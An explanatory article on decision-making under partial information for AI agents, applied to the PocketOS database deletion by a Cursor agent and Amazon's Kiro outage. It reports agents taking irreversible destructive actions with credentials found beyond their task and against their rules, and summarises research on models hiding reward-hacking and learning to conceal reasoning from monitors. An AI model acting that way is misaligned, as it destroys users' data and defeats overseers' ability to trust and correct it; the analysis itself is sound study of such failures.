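# How AI agents fail on partial information, and how incidents are attributed to their decisions

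## What it means to decide well on partial information

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions, usually through software tools, to pursue a goal set by a person or company. A coding agent, for instance, reads files, runs commands and edits a program until the program does what someone asked for. Almost all agents act on partial information, meaning that they can't observe everything that determines how their actions will turn out. A file may be out of date, or another team may depend on a server that looks idle. An action can therefore be sensible given everything the agent has seen and still destroy something valuable.

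An incident is an event in which the use of an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm. Afterwards, people may blame the agent, the user who gave the instruction, the developer who built the system, or the organisation that gave it access. Their arguments tend to mix up three questions: whether the agent chose badly, whether it could have found out more, and who decided what it could see. Well before language models could use tools, economists, philosophers and computer scientists had developed most of the vocabulary for distinguishing these questions.

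### States, observations and beliefs

Computer scientists model the agent's situation as a *partially observable Markov decision process*. *Bridging Commonsense Reasoning and Probabilistic Planning via a Probabilistic Action Language* (2019) gives a typical definition, which starts with a set S of states the world might be in and a set A of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′, and a reward function R expresses the goal by assigning a number to each such step. The information is partial because the agent receives only an observation from a set of possible observations, not the state itself. O(s′, a, o) is the probability that the agent observes o when action a has led to s′.

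Suppose a coding agent has to free up disk space and finds a storage volume. The volume either holds only test data or is shared with the production system that real customers use. The agent can see the volume's name but cannot tell which is the case.

Since the state is hidden, the agent works from a belief b, which assigns a probability to every state. After each action and observation it revises the belief by Bayes' rule, which *QMDP-Net* (2017) gives in this form:

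b′(s′) = η · O(s′, a, o) · Σ T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

The sum runs over every state s that the world might have been in before. For each candidate state s′, the agent adds up the ways of getting there, weighted by its old belief, and multiplies the total by how likely the new observation would be if s′ were true. The constant η rescales the results so that they add up to one. Say that production shares one volume in 1,000 at this company, and that names beginning with "test" are twenty times rarer on shared volumes than on the others. The agent starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 that the volume is shared, reads the name "test-data", and lowers the probability to about 1 in 20,000. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) notes the well-known result that, for choosing the next action, the belief summarises everything the agent has done and seen,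 so the agent can forget the details. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every belief, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

Agents built on language models do not normally keep a table of probabilities, and the theory does not require one. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) defines an agent by a function from everything it has perceived so far to an action, and leaves open whether anything like thinking happens in between. In this sense, an AI agent's belief is whatever it treats as true or likely when it chooses, which does not imply that it is conscious. An agent that deletes a volume without checking has treated the volume as safe to delete, and to that extent believed that it was.

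### Bounded rationality and bounded optimality

Efficient algorithms can find the best policy when an agent sees the state and knows how the world responds to its actions. When the agent only partially observes the state, no efficient algorithm finds the exact optimum, as *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) points out. If only the optimum counted as a good decision, nearly every agent in a world of any complexity would therefore fall short.

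Sixty years earlier, Herbert Simon had made much the same complaint about theories of human choice. His 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* criticized the "economic man" of economic theory, who knows the relevant facts, ranks all outcomes consistently and can calculate the best one. Simon wanted to replace him with a model of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms really have. His main device was the *aspiration level*. A person selling a house, who has to answer each offer before the next one comes, can set $15,000 as acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it, without comparing all possible sales. Simon tried a related procedure on two chess positions from the middle of a game. Looking eight moves ahead for each player gives about 10^24 legal continuations, but by searching only for clearly won positions he had to examine fewer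 than 100. In a 1956 follow-up he used the word "satisfice" for what organisms do when they find something good enough instead of the best. The phrase "bounded rationality" dates from 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. It now covers a family of theories about choosing with limited information, time and computation, and about judging the chooser by those limits.

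This leaves a gap. If an agent may stop at good enough, how good is that? The seller who sets the acceptable price at $2,000 also satisfices. Russell and Subramanian objected that Simon's work had produced no general account of how a limited agent *ought* to be built, and they proposed one, which they called bounded optimality:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L_M

M is a machine, and L_M is the set of all programs that M can run. E is a set of environments, each with a probability, and V(l, M, E) is the expected utility when M runs the program l in those environments. "Argmax" picks the program with the highest value, so the bounded-optimal program is the one M can run that does best in the environments it will meet. A perfectly rational agent would have to be the best of all conceivable functions from observations to actions, including functions that no machine could compute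 in time. Russell and Subramanian mention a chess program that always finds the right move but may take 10^50 times too long.

Their worked example has three decision rules, which produce actions of quality 0.2 after 2 seconds, 0.5 after 5 seconds, and 0.7 after 7 seconds. If the agent must act at 6 seconds, the 5-second rule is best because the 7-second rule has not finished. If the deadline is instead equally likely to fall at any moment within ten seconds, the 5-second rule on its own has a 50% chance of finishing in time, for an expected quality of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The 7-second rule has a 30% chance, for an expected quality of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Leaving the 7-second rule unused is therefore not a mistake, although it would look like one to an observer who noticed only that the agent had a better rule and didn't use it.

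Bounded optimality is a property of programs, measured over a range of environments, so the term does not apply to single actions. The best possible program for a machine may still do something disastrous in a particular case. It is also rarely possible to say what the best program is. Russell and Subramanian proved results for simple tasks such as sorting mail, but said they could not yet identify the best chess program for a computer with eight megabytes of memory. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, find bounded optimality the most attractive of the standards they consider, but concede that it is often out of reach. An incident investigator can use the concept more modestly, by asking whether some other program, on the same machine and with the same access, would have done better across the cases it was likely to meet, instead of asking whether the action was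 the best one.

### What a check is worth

Simon's paper already treats finding things out as part of the decision. A chooser may begin with a coarse idea of where each action leads and can refine it, and if refining costs something, then how far to go is one more thing to decide. The deletion case shows how that works with numbers, all of them invented. (The choice itself is realistic enough: a coding agent deleted the database of a company called PocketOS.)

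Deleting the volume gains 10 if it holds test data and loses 10,000 if production shares it. Checking the system to see which machines use the volume loses 1 and always gives the right answer. The probability that production shares the volume is p.

| Action | Test data only | Shared with production | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete at once | +10 | −10,000 | 10(1 − p) − 10,000p |
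| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check, then delete only if safe | +9 | −1 | 10(1 − p) − 1 |

The expected result of checking first is higher than that of deleting at once by 10,000p − 1, so checking is better exactly when p is greater than 1 in 10,000. An agent that believes the chance is 1 in 20,000 expects about 9.5 from deleting at once and about 9.0 from checking first, so given that belief, it is correct to delete without checking. The *value of information* is how much better an agent expects to do if it checks a fact before acting, before subtracting anything for the check itself. For this agent it is 10,000 × 1/20,000, or 0.5, which is less than the 1 subtracted for checking.

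Once p passes about 1 in 1,000, deleting blind is worse than leaving the volume alone, and checking is worthwhile because the agent can still get the gain of 10 when the volume is harmless. Checking remains the best of the three options until p reaches 9 in 10, after which the agent should leave the volume alone. A less reliable check is worth less. If it catches only half of the shared volumes, p must be twice as high, at 1 in 5,000, before checking is better than deleting blind.

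The agent's figure of 1 in 20,000 depends on its assumption that names beginning with "test" are twenty times rarer on shared volumes than on others. Perhaps engineers at this company often start with a test volume, connect production to it later and never rename it, so that such names are half as common on shared volumes as on the rest. In that case, the agent should have put the probability at about 1 in 2,000 after reading the name. The check would then be worth 5, and the agent should have made it. Its arithmetic would still be correct, but based on a wrong estimate of how much a name shows.

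### Limits that somebody chose

Simon treated the limits on a decision-maker mostly as given. He observed that some of them lie "within the skin" of the organism, such as its speed or its powers of calculation, and that the state of information can be counted as a characteristic of the decision-maker just as well as of its surroundings. With an AI agent, by contrast, people decide what it will remember, what it will aim at, which files and messages reach it, which tools it has, and how much time and computation it may use. The developer makes some of these decisions, and the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, makes others.

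Russell and Subramanian go part of the way towards this. In their framework the utility function sits outside the agent and defines the designer's problem, and they stress that programs are what designers control. But the machine and the environment stay fixed while the designer searches for the best program. A deployer can change those too, which alters the right decision in the deletion case. If the agent has no command that lists which systems use a volume, and piecing the answer together lowers utility by 5, it should delete unchecked whenever the probability that the volume is in use is below 1 in 2,000. If checking lowers utility by 20, because only a colleague in another time zone knows the answer, it is never worthwhile, since the deletion can't gain that much. A backup reduces the loss from a wrong deletion instead of changing the check. If it cuts that loss from 10,000 to 100, deleting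 without a check is sensible up to a probability of 1 in 100.

The same well-functioning agent will take more or less risk depending on how hard it is to check its information and how large the loss from a mistake would be. The people who set those conditions have largely determined the level of risk before the agent starts. Saying that the agent did the best it could with what it had is therefore a poor defence of a deployment, even if it is true, because it doesn't explain why the agent had so little to work with.

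The table also leaves out whether the agent has authority to act. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, separates capability from authority, since an agent may be able to delete a database without anyone having authorised it to do so for the goal at hand. An agent could therefore get every expected value right and still lack the authority to delete the volume. Foster also doubts that anyone can verify in advance everything an agent might propose, and recommends enforcing the important prohibitions in a small, trusted mechanism outside the agent, such as a sandbox or a permission system, that blocks forbidden actions whatever the agent proposes. The deployer then no longer has to rely on the agent being right about the volume.

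### Bad outcomes and bad decisions

Suppose the agent that puts the chance at 1 in 20,000 is correct about the rate, but it deletes the volume and production goes down. Over 20,000 such cases, including one disaster, always deleting at once yields a total of 189,990, while always checking yields 179,990. The agent followed the better policy and met the one case in which that policy does terribly. The outcome was a catastrophe, but the decision was right given the information available, which is the classical standard for judging it. Russell and Subramanian remark that decision theory takes expectations over the agent's own beliefs, so even perfect rationality does not require omniscience.

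People find this hard to remember once they know the outcome, because they then overrate how foreseeable it was. Psychologists call this tendency *hindsight bias*. Incident investigators have particular trouble resisting it because they see the case that went wrong and none of the 19,999 that went well, and because the overlooked warning draws their attention away from the other documents in the file.

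Still, the outcome is evidence about whether the agent's belief was accurate. If an investigator initially thinks the true rate was equally likely to be 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000, the loss should lead them to favour the higher rate by ten to one, because the loss was ten times more probable at that rate. Hindsight bias occurs when the investigator goes from this legitimate inference to concluding that the agent had the evidence for the higher rate available at the time.

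Foster proposes building the distinction into the definition of correctness for agents. Computer scientists usually consider a program correct if it gives the right output for its input. Foster suggests that an agent's correctness may have to be relative to the information, time and resources available when it made the decision. An agent would then behave correctly if it decided reasonably given what it knew and could do, even if it failed to reach its goal. This criterion applies the idea of bounded rationality to engineering. Foster offers it tentatively, alongside others, and explicitly leaves questions of accountability for separate treatment.

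Some of the other criteria can lead to different judgments. One is *regret*, the gap between what the agent achieved and what the best policy with full information would have achieved. In the unlucky case the agent's regret is 10,000, because a fully informed agent would have left the volume alone. Averaged over all the cases, its regret is 0.5, which is exactly the value of the check it skipped, so a large regret in one case is weak evidence about the quality of the policy. Another criterion is the *safety envelope*, a set of states that the agent must stay within whatever its goal. If the envelope excludes the loss of production data, the deletion violated it, however reasonable the decision was. The same deletion can therefore be correct on one of Foster's criteria and a violation on another, and people who disagree about whether an agent malfunctioned may simply be using different criteria.

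It is also unclear how much "what it knows" should include. A narrow reading rewards ignorance, because an agent that never looks never learns of anything against its plan. Considering the value of information fixes this at least partly, because not looking is also a choice. An agent that skips a check worth 5 to save 1 has decided badly given what it already knew. The problem remains when an agent is so confident in a false belief that the check looks worthless to it. In that case, one has to ask whether the evidence supported the belief, and a calculation that starts from the belief cannot answer that.

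Philosophers have a more general version of this dispute, about whether limits should lower the standard or only excuse a failure to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes epistemologists who favour the lower standard. They argue that we shouldn't demand complete consistency, because no human being can check all of their beliefs for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon at first kept maximising expected utility as the norm, but doubted that anyone could follow it. The choice between these views matters less for incidents, because either one requires establishing what the agent had seen and what a check would have required.

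### Three ways to fail and three things to attribute

Three agents delete the same shared volume without checking whether it is shared. The first has a *false belief*. It puts the chance of sharing at 1 in 20,000 when the evidence supports 1 in 2,000, and acts sensibly on the wrong figure. The second makes a *bad choice given its belief*. It puts the chance at 1 in 100 and deletes anyway, although deleting at once has an expected value of about −90 and checking has one of about +9. The third has the *wrong goal*. Its instructions cover only freeing space, and it gives the loss of production data a value of −10 instead of −10,000. It correctly believes the chance is 1 in 2,000, but at that value checking would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 1 in 10.

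The act and the damage are the same in all three cases, but the remedies have little in common. Better evidence would have stopped the agent with the false belief but not the other two. Behaviour alone does not reveal which case occurred. Ortega and colleagues observe that for any policy, one can construct an objective that makes it optimal, so a defender can always say that the agent did well at something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar dispute about people who act as though small risks were larger than they are. Some researchers read this as a mistake about the odds and others as a preference. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi argue that language models often appear irrational because people evaluate them by measures other than the goals of their training. On that view, many apparent errors of reasoning would count as wrong goals. Telling the cases apart requires evidence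 from the episode itself, such as the agent's instructions, the results its tools returned and any text in which it reasoned about the risk, so far as that text reflects what drove the choice.

An agent may hold a false belief because it misread good evidence or because someone gave it bad evidence, and the belief looks the same either way. Asking which of these happened goes beyond the agent's decision to attribution, which means identifying what or who an incident is due to.

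"Due to" has at least three senses. Suppose an agent deletes a shared volume named "test-data" that has no backup. In the *causal* sense, the harm is due to what produced it, which is the delete command together with the missing backup. In the *explanatory* sense, it is due to whatever makes the event intelligible, which may be the volume's name. In the *normative* sense, it is due to whoever should answer for it. The engineer who named the volume three years ago is part of the cause and the explanation, but may deserve no blame at all if the name was accurate then. A manager who refused to pay for backups may hardly figure in an account of the agent's reasoning and still bear most of the responsibility. When a company says an outage was "due to" human error or the AI, readers need to know which sense it means, because evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

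The usual tool for the causal sense is the *but-for test*, under which an act or condition is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The delete command was a cause because the data would have survived without it.

Many other things also count as causes under the but-for test. The data would have survived if the name had not been misleading, if the agent had lacked permission to delete, if there had been a backup, or if nobody had decided to buy an agent. The test does not rank these causes. In other cases it identifies too few. If two agents send the same delete command at the same moment, the data would have been lost even if one of them had not acted, so on a strict reading neither caused the loss. The answer also depends on what we assume would have happened instead. If the agent had not deleted the volume, it might have checked, or a hurried engineer might have deleted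 the volume by hand an hour later.

With AI agents, the more common difficulty is having too many causes. Foster describes failures that build up over a sequence of decisions, each reasonable given the agent's goal and information at the time, that together lead to an outcome nobody wanted. Every step may pass the but-for test without any of them being a mistake. Assigning blame then also requires considering what each party knew or could have found out, which the test leaves out. Computer scientists have proposed formal definitions of blame that depend on this information.

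## A coding agent deletes a company's database

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the storage volume that held the company's production database, which was hosted by the cloud provider Railway. The agent was the one built into the code editor Cursor, and it was running on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. Most of what is publicly known about the incident comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a long post that the company's founder, Jer Crane, published on X the next day.

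### The sequence of events

According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate version of the system where developers test changes before customers get them. It ran into a credential mismatch, which he doesn't describe further, and set out to fix it by deleting a Railway volume. This required an API token, a string of characters that lets a program send commands to Railway on a customer's behalf. The agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains.

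The agent then sent Railway a single request containing the command "volumeDelete" and the volume's ID. Railway's system did not require confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. It also erased the backups attached to the volume, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to pick up cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

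PocketOS got its data back. Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), reproduced a 27 April post in which Crane announced that Railway's chief executive had just told him the data was recovered. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirmed that the customer was running again with all its data. Techzine, however, wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover the data of recent months, and The Indian Express, in *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, wrote that significant gaps persisted. Both accounts match the situation in Crane's first post and neither mentions the later recovery, so they are probably out of date.

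A more important conflict is over what the agent was told to do. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) says that the agent had access to Railway from the start and misread a command to "clean up unused resources". Neither detail is in Crane's post, which the article gives as its source. If the agent was given that command, it misjudged the scope of a request, whereas in Crane's account nobody asked it to delete anything.

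Railway's version supports the core of Crane's story. Abdelwahab prints the same delete command and agrees that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that the deletion ran immediately. These points are fairly secure because Railway and Crane had opposite interests. The details of the task, the mismatch and the agent's instructions come mostly from Crane, whose post is not always careful. It quotes a reply from Railway's chief executive to his public complaint, then later says that the chief executive had not responded publicly. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, and Live Science reported in *'I violated every principle I was given'* that it was still waiting for Anthropic to answer.

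### What the agent could have checked

The agent lacked three facts: whether the volume belonged only to staging, where the backups were, and how much the token allowed.

The agent could have checked the first with one or two queries. Ten days before the deletion, Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* included a query that lists all volumes in a project and another that returns a volume's details in a specific environment. The token gave access to everything in the account, so it should have worked for these queries too.

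Nobody has publicly explained how a staging task ended with the deletion of production data. The agent may have picked up the wrong volume ID, or the ID may have covered both environments. A reply in *environmentId required input for volumeCreate but failing silently*, a thread on Railway's help forum, distinguishes a volume as a "concept" from the instance of it that exists in an environment. A reply in *Volume Limit Counting Issue* explains that volumes for the same service in different environments count only once towards a project's limit. The delete command names a volume but no environment, so the agent may have correctly identified the volume that staging used and still been wrong about what else the command would delete.

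The second fact was in Railway's documentation. At least two months before the incident, it listed "wiping a volume deletes all backups" among the caveats of the backup feature. PocketOS could have read this as easily as the agent could. Another customer, tlonny, knew about it well before April and asked for a workaround in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer. An agent that had read only the documentation would therefore have overestimated how permanent the deletion was, which is safer than underestimating it.

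The token's permissions were harder to establish. Crane says Railway gave no warning that a token made for domains could also delete volumes, and Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice of scope obvious. A harmless query would have shown the agent that the token gave access to production, but not that it could delete anything there. The agent sent the command even though, if it took the token for a domain key, it should have expected Railway to refuse.

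### Whether the deletion was reasonable

One can defend the agent's decision. Some database servers save their password to the volume when they first start and ignore later changes to the settings, so developers sometimes wipe a test volume to fix a password mismatch. Crane doesn't say whether this was such a case. If it was, and if the volume had held only test data, deleting it would have been a crude but ordinary repair, since staging is kept separate from production so that people can be careless in staging.

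However, the agent's information also included its instructions. The rule that the agent later cited prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them. This wording does not strictly cover deleting a cloud volume, because git is a program that tracks versions of code and the deletion was not a git command. The agent seems to have had a broader rule as well. ServiceNow reports in *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* that Crane opened his project rules on camera, and that they prohibited guessing and running destructive commands without a request from the user. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, so it has a commercial interest in the story's lesson, but here it is describing a file that Crane showed its interviewer.

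Under either wording, the deletion was not locally reasonable. Railway described it as permanent, nobody had asked for it, and the agent could have queried the volume or asked Crane. By the value-of-information calculation in the previous section, even a slight doubt would have justified a query that takes about a second. The agent apparently had a false belief about what the volume contained, but it also made a bad choice, because its evidence was too weak to justify skipping the check. Even if the volume had been disposable, the agent would still have been using a key meant for something else to take an action its rules reserved for the user.

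### Four attributions and the but-for test

The first attribution is to the agent. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". The agent's command passes the but-for test, since PocketOS would not have lost its data without it. But the command behind nearly every deletion passes this test, so it doesn't distinguish a careless agent from one that somebody put in a position where it was likely to fail.

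Crane is harder on Cursor. He cites documentation in which Cursor says its guardrails "can stop shell executions or tool calls" that threaten production, and he notes that Cursor recommends human approval for privileged operations. He does not say whether these guardrails were switched on at PocketOS, or whether the agent had standing permission to run commands. Cursor would have prevented the harm only if an active guardrail had recognised a web request as destructive and a person had then refused it. Crane also notes that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in a mode meant to restrict the agent to reading. The bug makes his complaint more plausible, but it is not evidence that the same thing happened in April.

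The case against Railway's interface is stronger. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletion through the API took effect immediately. A Railway employee confirmed the difference in a reply to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, and the company has since given both methods the same delay. If the API had used that delay on 24 April, Crane could have undone the deletion within minutes of noticing it. A confirmation step would have been less reliable, because an agent that has decided to delete a volume can also fill in a confirmation field. Crane therefore asks for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself.

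The result of the but-for test for the token depends on which alternative token one imagines. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also has tokens limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment, and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope available. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion of production data. But Crane wanted to manage domains, and if those belonged to the live service, he would have needed a token for production. That token might well have allowed the volume's deletion too, because the narrower tokens that Abdelwahab recommends for automated work differ in where they apply, not in which operations they permit. A token restricted to domain operations would have prevented the deletion whichever domains Crane wanted to manage.

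The fourth attribution is to PocketOS. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, in *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI*, attributes the loss partly to a decision to give an agent access to production. Information Age reports in *Gone in 9 seconds* that Crane answered such critics, "Didn't give it access, it found it". This is a weak defence, because an agent that can read the files on a machine can use any key in them, whether or not anyone meant to grant it access. If PocketOS had kept the token where the agent could not read it, the deletion would have failed. Crane argues more convincingly that he would never have stored the token there if he had known what it could do. That affects how much blame he deserves, but his set-up was still a cause.

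The answers also depend on how the harm is described. If Railway's account of the recovery is right, the main database was not permanently lost, and the damage was the outage and a weekend of manual work. A recent backup elsewhere would not have stopped the deletion, but PocketOS could have restored it on Friday evening. The copy that did exist could also have been restored then. A forum reply in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* explains that Railway keeps snapshots for deletions at the infrastructure level and used one here. For over 30 hours, Crane didn't know this and Railway couldn't tell him whether the snapshot would help. A good part of the harm therefore came from people acting on partial information after the agent had finished.

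All four attributions identify causes, at least under some assumptions. Railway seems to bear the most responsibility, because its dashboard already delayed deletions and it needed only days to extend the delay to its API. PocketOS seems to bear nearly as much, for relying on backups that would be deleted along with the original data. ServiceNow goes further, blaming the architecture and writing that the model "didn't fail". But better architecture would have limited the damage from the agent's decision without making the decision any better.

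### The agent's confession

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. It replied that it had guessed, without verifying, that "deleting a staging volume via the API would be scoped to staging only", and that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents the reply as "the agent on the record, in writing", and the reply became the most famous part of the story.

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from the text it already has. In a coding session, that text includes the system's rules, the user's requests, the commands so far and their results. When the user asks why the agent did something, the question becomes part of that text and the model writes a plausible continuation. It has no separate record of why it acted. In the original session, the model can draw on its internal processing of the earlier text, but its answer isn't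 guaranteed to state what caused the action. In a new session, it has only the user's description. ServiceNow asked Crane whether the agent's explanation came from the original session or a new one, but its article doesn't include his answer.

The tone of the reply is poor evidence of why the agent deleted the database. Live Science cites studies in which agents adapt their writing to please the user, and Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* attributes the reply to an obsequious chatbot. When an angry founder asks for an explanation, an agent is likely to apologize whatever the reason for the deletion.

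Others can check much of the confession's content. The rules are in a file, and the session log would show whether the user asked for a deletion and whether the agent looked up the volume first. If the log confirms them, these parts of the confession are true, but the confession isn't needed to establish them. Only the agent could supply the claim that it believed the deletion would affect staging alone. This claim would settle whether there was a false belief, but it is also the claim for which the confession is the weakest evidence.

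### Experiments on explanations and reasoning text

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compared how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 with how it explained the sum. They traced the model's internal features and found that one pathway estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The model had learned to explain addition the way people do separately from learning to add.

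Another experiment, in Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), comes even closer to Crane's question. Lindsey inserted a word the model had not chosen into its reply, such as "bread" in an answer about a crooked painting, and asked whether it had meant to write that. The model normally called the word an accident. But when Lindsey artificially activated the model's internal representation of "bread" at an earlier point in the conversation, the model tended to accept the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Its answer depended partly on its earlier internal activity, which is more than sceptics of the confession usually allow. This dependence was unreliable, however. In a related test, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, noticed and named an artificially activated concept only about 20% of the time.

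Many models also write out reasoning before they act. This reasoning can influence the action, but it often omits factors that changed the model's answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option A or an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. They then looked at cases where adding the hint made the model switch to the hinted answer, a comparison much like a but-for test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In a second experiment, they trained a model in environments with a loophole that earned reward for wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the loophole more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six environments it mentioned the loophole in fewer than 2%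 of cases.

Models also deny using information, which is more damaging than leaving it out. *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (Walden, 2026) extended the design by asking models directly about unusual content in the prompt. The models denied relying on hints that demonstrably affected their answers, even when the instructions allowed them to use hints.

Despite these results, reasoning text can still be useful evidence. A model can easily use a hint to a multiple-choice question without writing anything down. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) made the hints complicated enough that the models had to work through them in writing, and the text then generally revealed the hints' influence. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the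 Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, studied a model that was learning to cheat on coding tasks, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem. A second model caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, and about 60% when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the first model for reasoning openly about cheating, it kept cheating and learned not to write about it.

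To carry out the deletion at PocketOS, the agent had to find a token, identify a volume and compose a request. Any reasoning text from those steps would probably be informative about its plan. But the text might not mention whether the volume was safe to delete, because an agent that simply assumes this has no need to write it down. The models in most of these experiments are also older than Claude Opus 4.6, so the percentages do not apply to it. Text written before the command would still be better evidence of what the agent believed than an apology written afterward, but Crane's post reproduces only the apology.

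## Two Amazon outages with disputed causes

Amazon has published only short statements about two outages in which its engineers used AI tools, and both times it attributed the failure to people and settings. Journalists with access to employees and internal documents gave a different account. They and Amazon disagree less about what happened than about which part of it was the cause.

### The interruption of AWS Cost Explorer

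Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, offers a tool called Cost Explorer that shows customers what they are spending. In December 2025, the tool failed in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The outage was much smaller than the one in October 2025, when a fault in AWS's own automation disrupted services around the world. The December outage became news only in February 2026, when the Financial Times reported that an AI agent was involved.

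The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the newspaper's account, which came from four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make certain changes. The agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", the servers, software and settings on which a service runs. The interruption lasted 13 hours. According to the same account, AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as their operators, and the engineers did not need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require.

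In its public reply, Amazon called the interruption "brief" and attributed it to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". The company said that a role, which is a named set of permissions, had been set up wrongly, and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It also said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption.

Despite their difference in tone, both accounts accept that the service failed, that someone was using Kiro, and that the permissions were too broad. Amazon told the Financial Times it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved" and said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the central claim, that the agent had deleted a production environment. Amazon also gave no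 duration to compare with the 13 hours.

The sides also dispute a second event. Several employees told the Financial Times that another Amazon tool, Q Developer, had been involved in a separate disruption. Amazon's post called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event took place in a part of Amazon outside AWS. The disagreement is therefore at least partly about which division had the incident. Q Developer's role in the event remains unknown.

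AWS wrote an internal report on the December outage but never shared it publicly, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Without that report or the agent's activity log, nobody outside AWS can say what information Kiro had. Deleting and rebuilding an environment is a sensible repair when the environment is disposable and the files needed to rebuild it are complete, but a bad one when customers are using the service and rebuilding takes half a day. Kiro may have been able to check easily which case applied, but that depends on what the engineers told it and what its tools could show it.

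The engineer's role is just as unclear. Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action unless users configure it otherwise. The engineer may have seen a proposal to delete the environment and approved it, which would make the decision partly theirs. Or they may have turned the requests off, accepting a general risk without considering this deletion. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests the second possibility but doesn't confirm it.

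The OECD's AI-generated entry, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), attributes the outage to a malfunction and describes Kiro's changes as "unauthorized", but the Financial Times's sources said that engineers had allowed them. An agent that uses the permissions it was given on its assigned task may make a terrible decision without malfunctioning in any ordinary sense.

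### Could any tool have done it?

Amazon mainly argues that the misconfigured role could have led to the same failure with any tool, or with none. This is true as a claim about what was possible, since an engineer with the same permissions could have typed the same deletion, or a faulty script could have run it.

Even if an engineer could have made the same mistake by hand, using an agent may have made it more likely. To take invented numbers, if engineers working by hand deleted a live environment once in 10,000 repairs and an agent did so once in 500, giving the repairs to the agent would make a deletion twenty times as likely. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it did not say whether it had compared repairs done with and without them, or how many of each.

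Amazon's statements conflate the claim that the permission was necessary for the harm with the claim that the agent's choice was not a cause. The first is probably right, since a suitably narrow role would have blocked the deletion. The second doesn't follow from it, because harm can have more than one necessary cause. If the Financial Times's account is correct, both the role that allowed the deletion and the agent's decision to delete pass the but-for test.

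Amazon has not claimed that the engineer, working alone, would also have deleted the environment. Its argument would be stronger if it could show this, because the outage would then have happened even without Kiro, although the agent's command would still be what produced it.

If the failure could have happened with any tool or any person at the keyboard, then the engineer is no more to blame than the tool. "User error" might instead mean a mistake by whoever set up the role, but Amazon hasn't said who that was, and people don't usually configure their own permissions.

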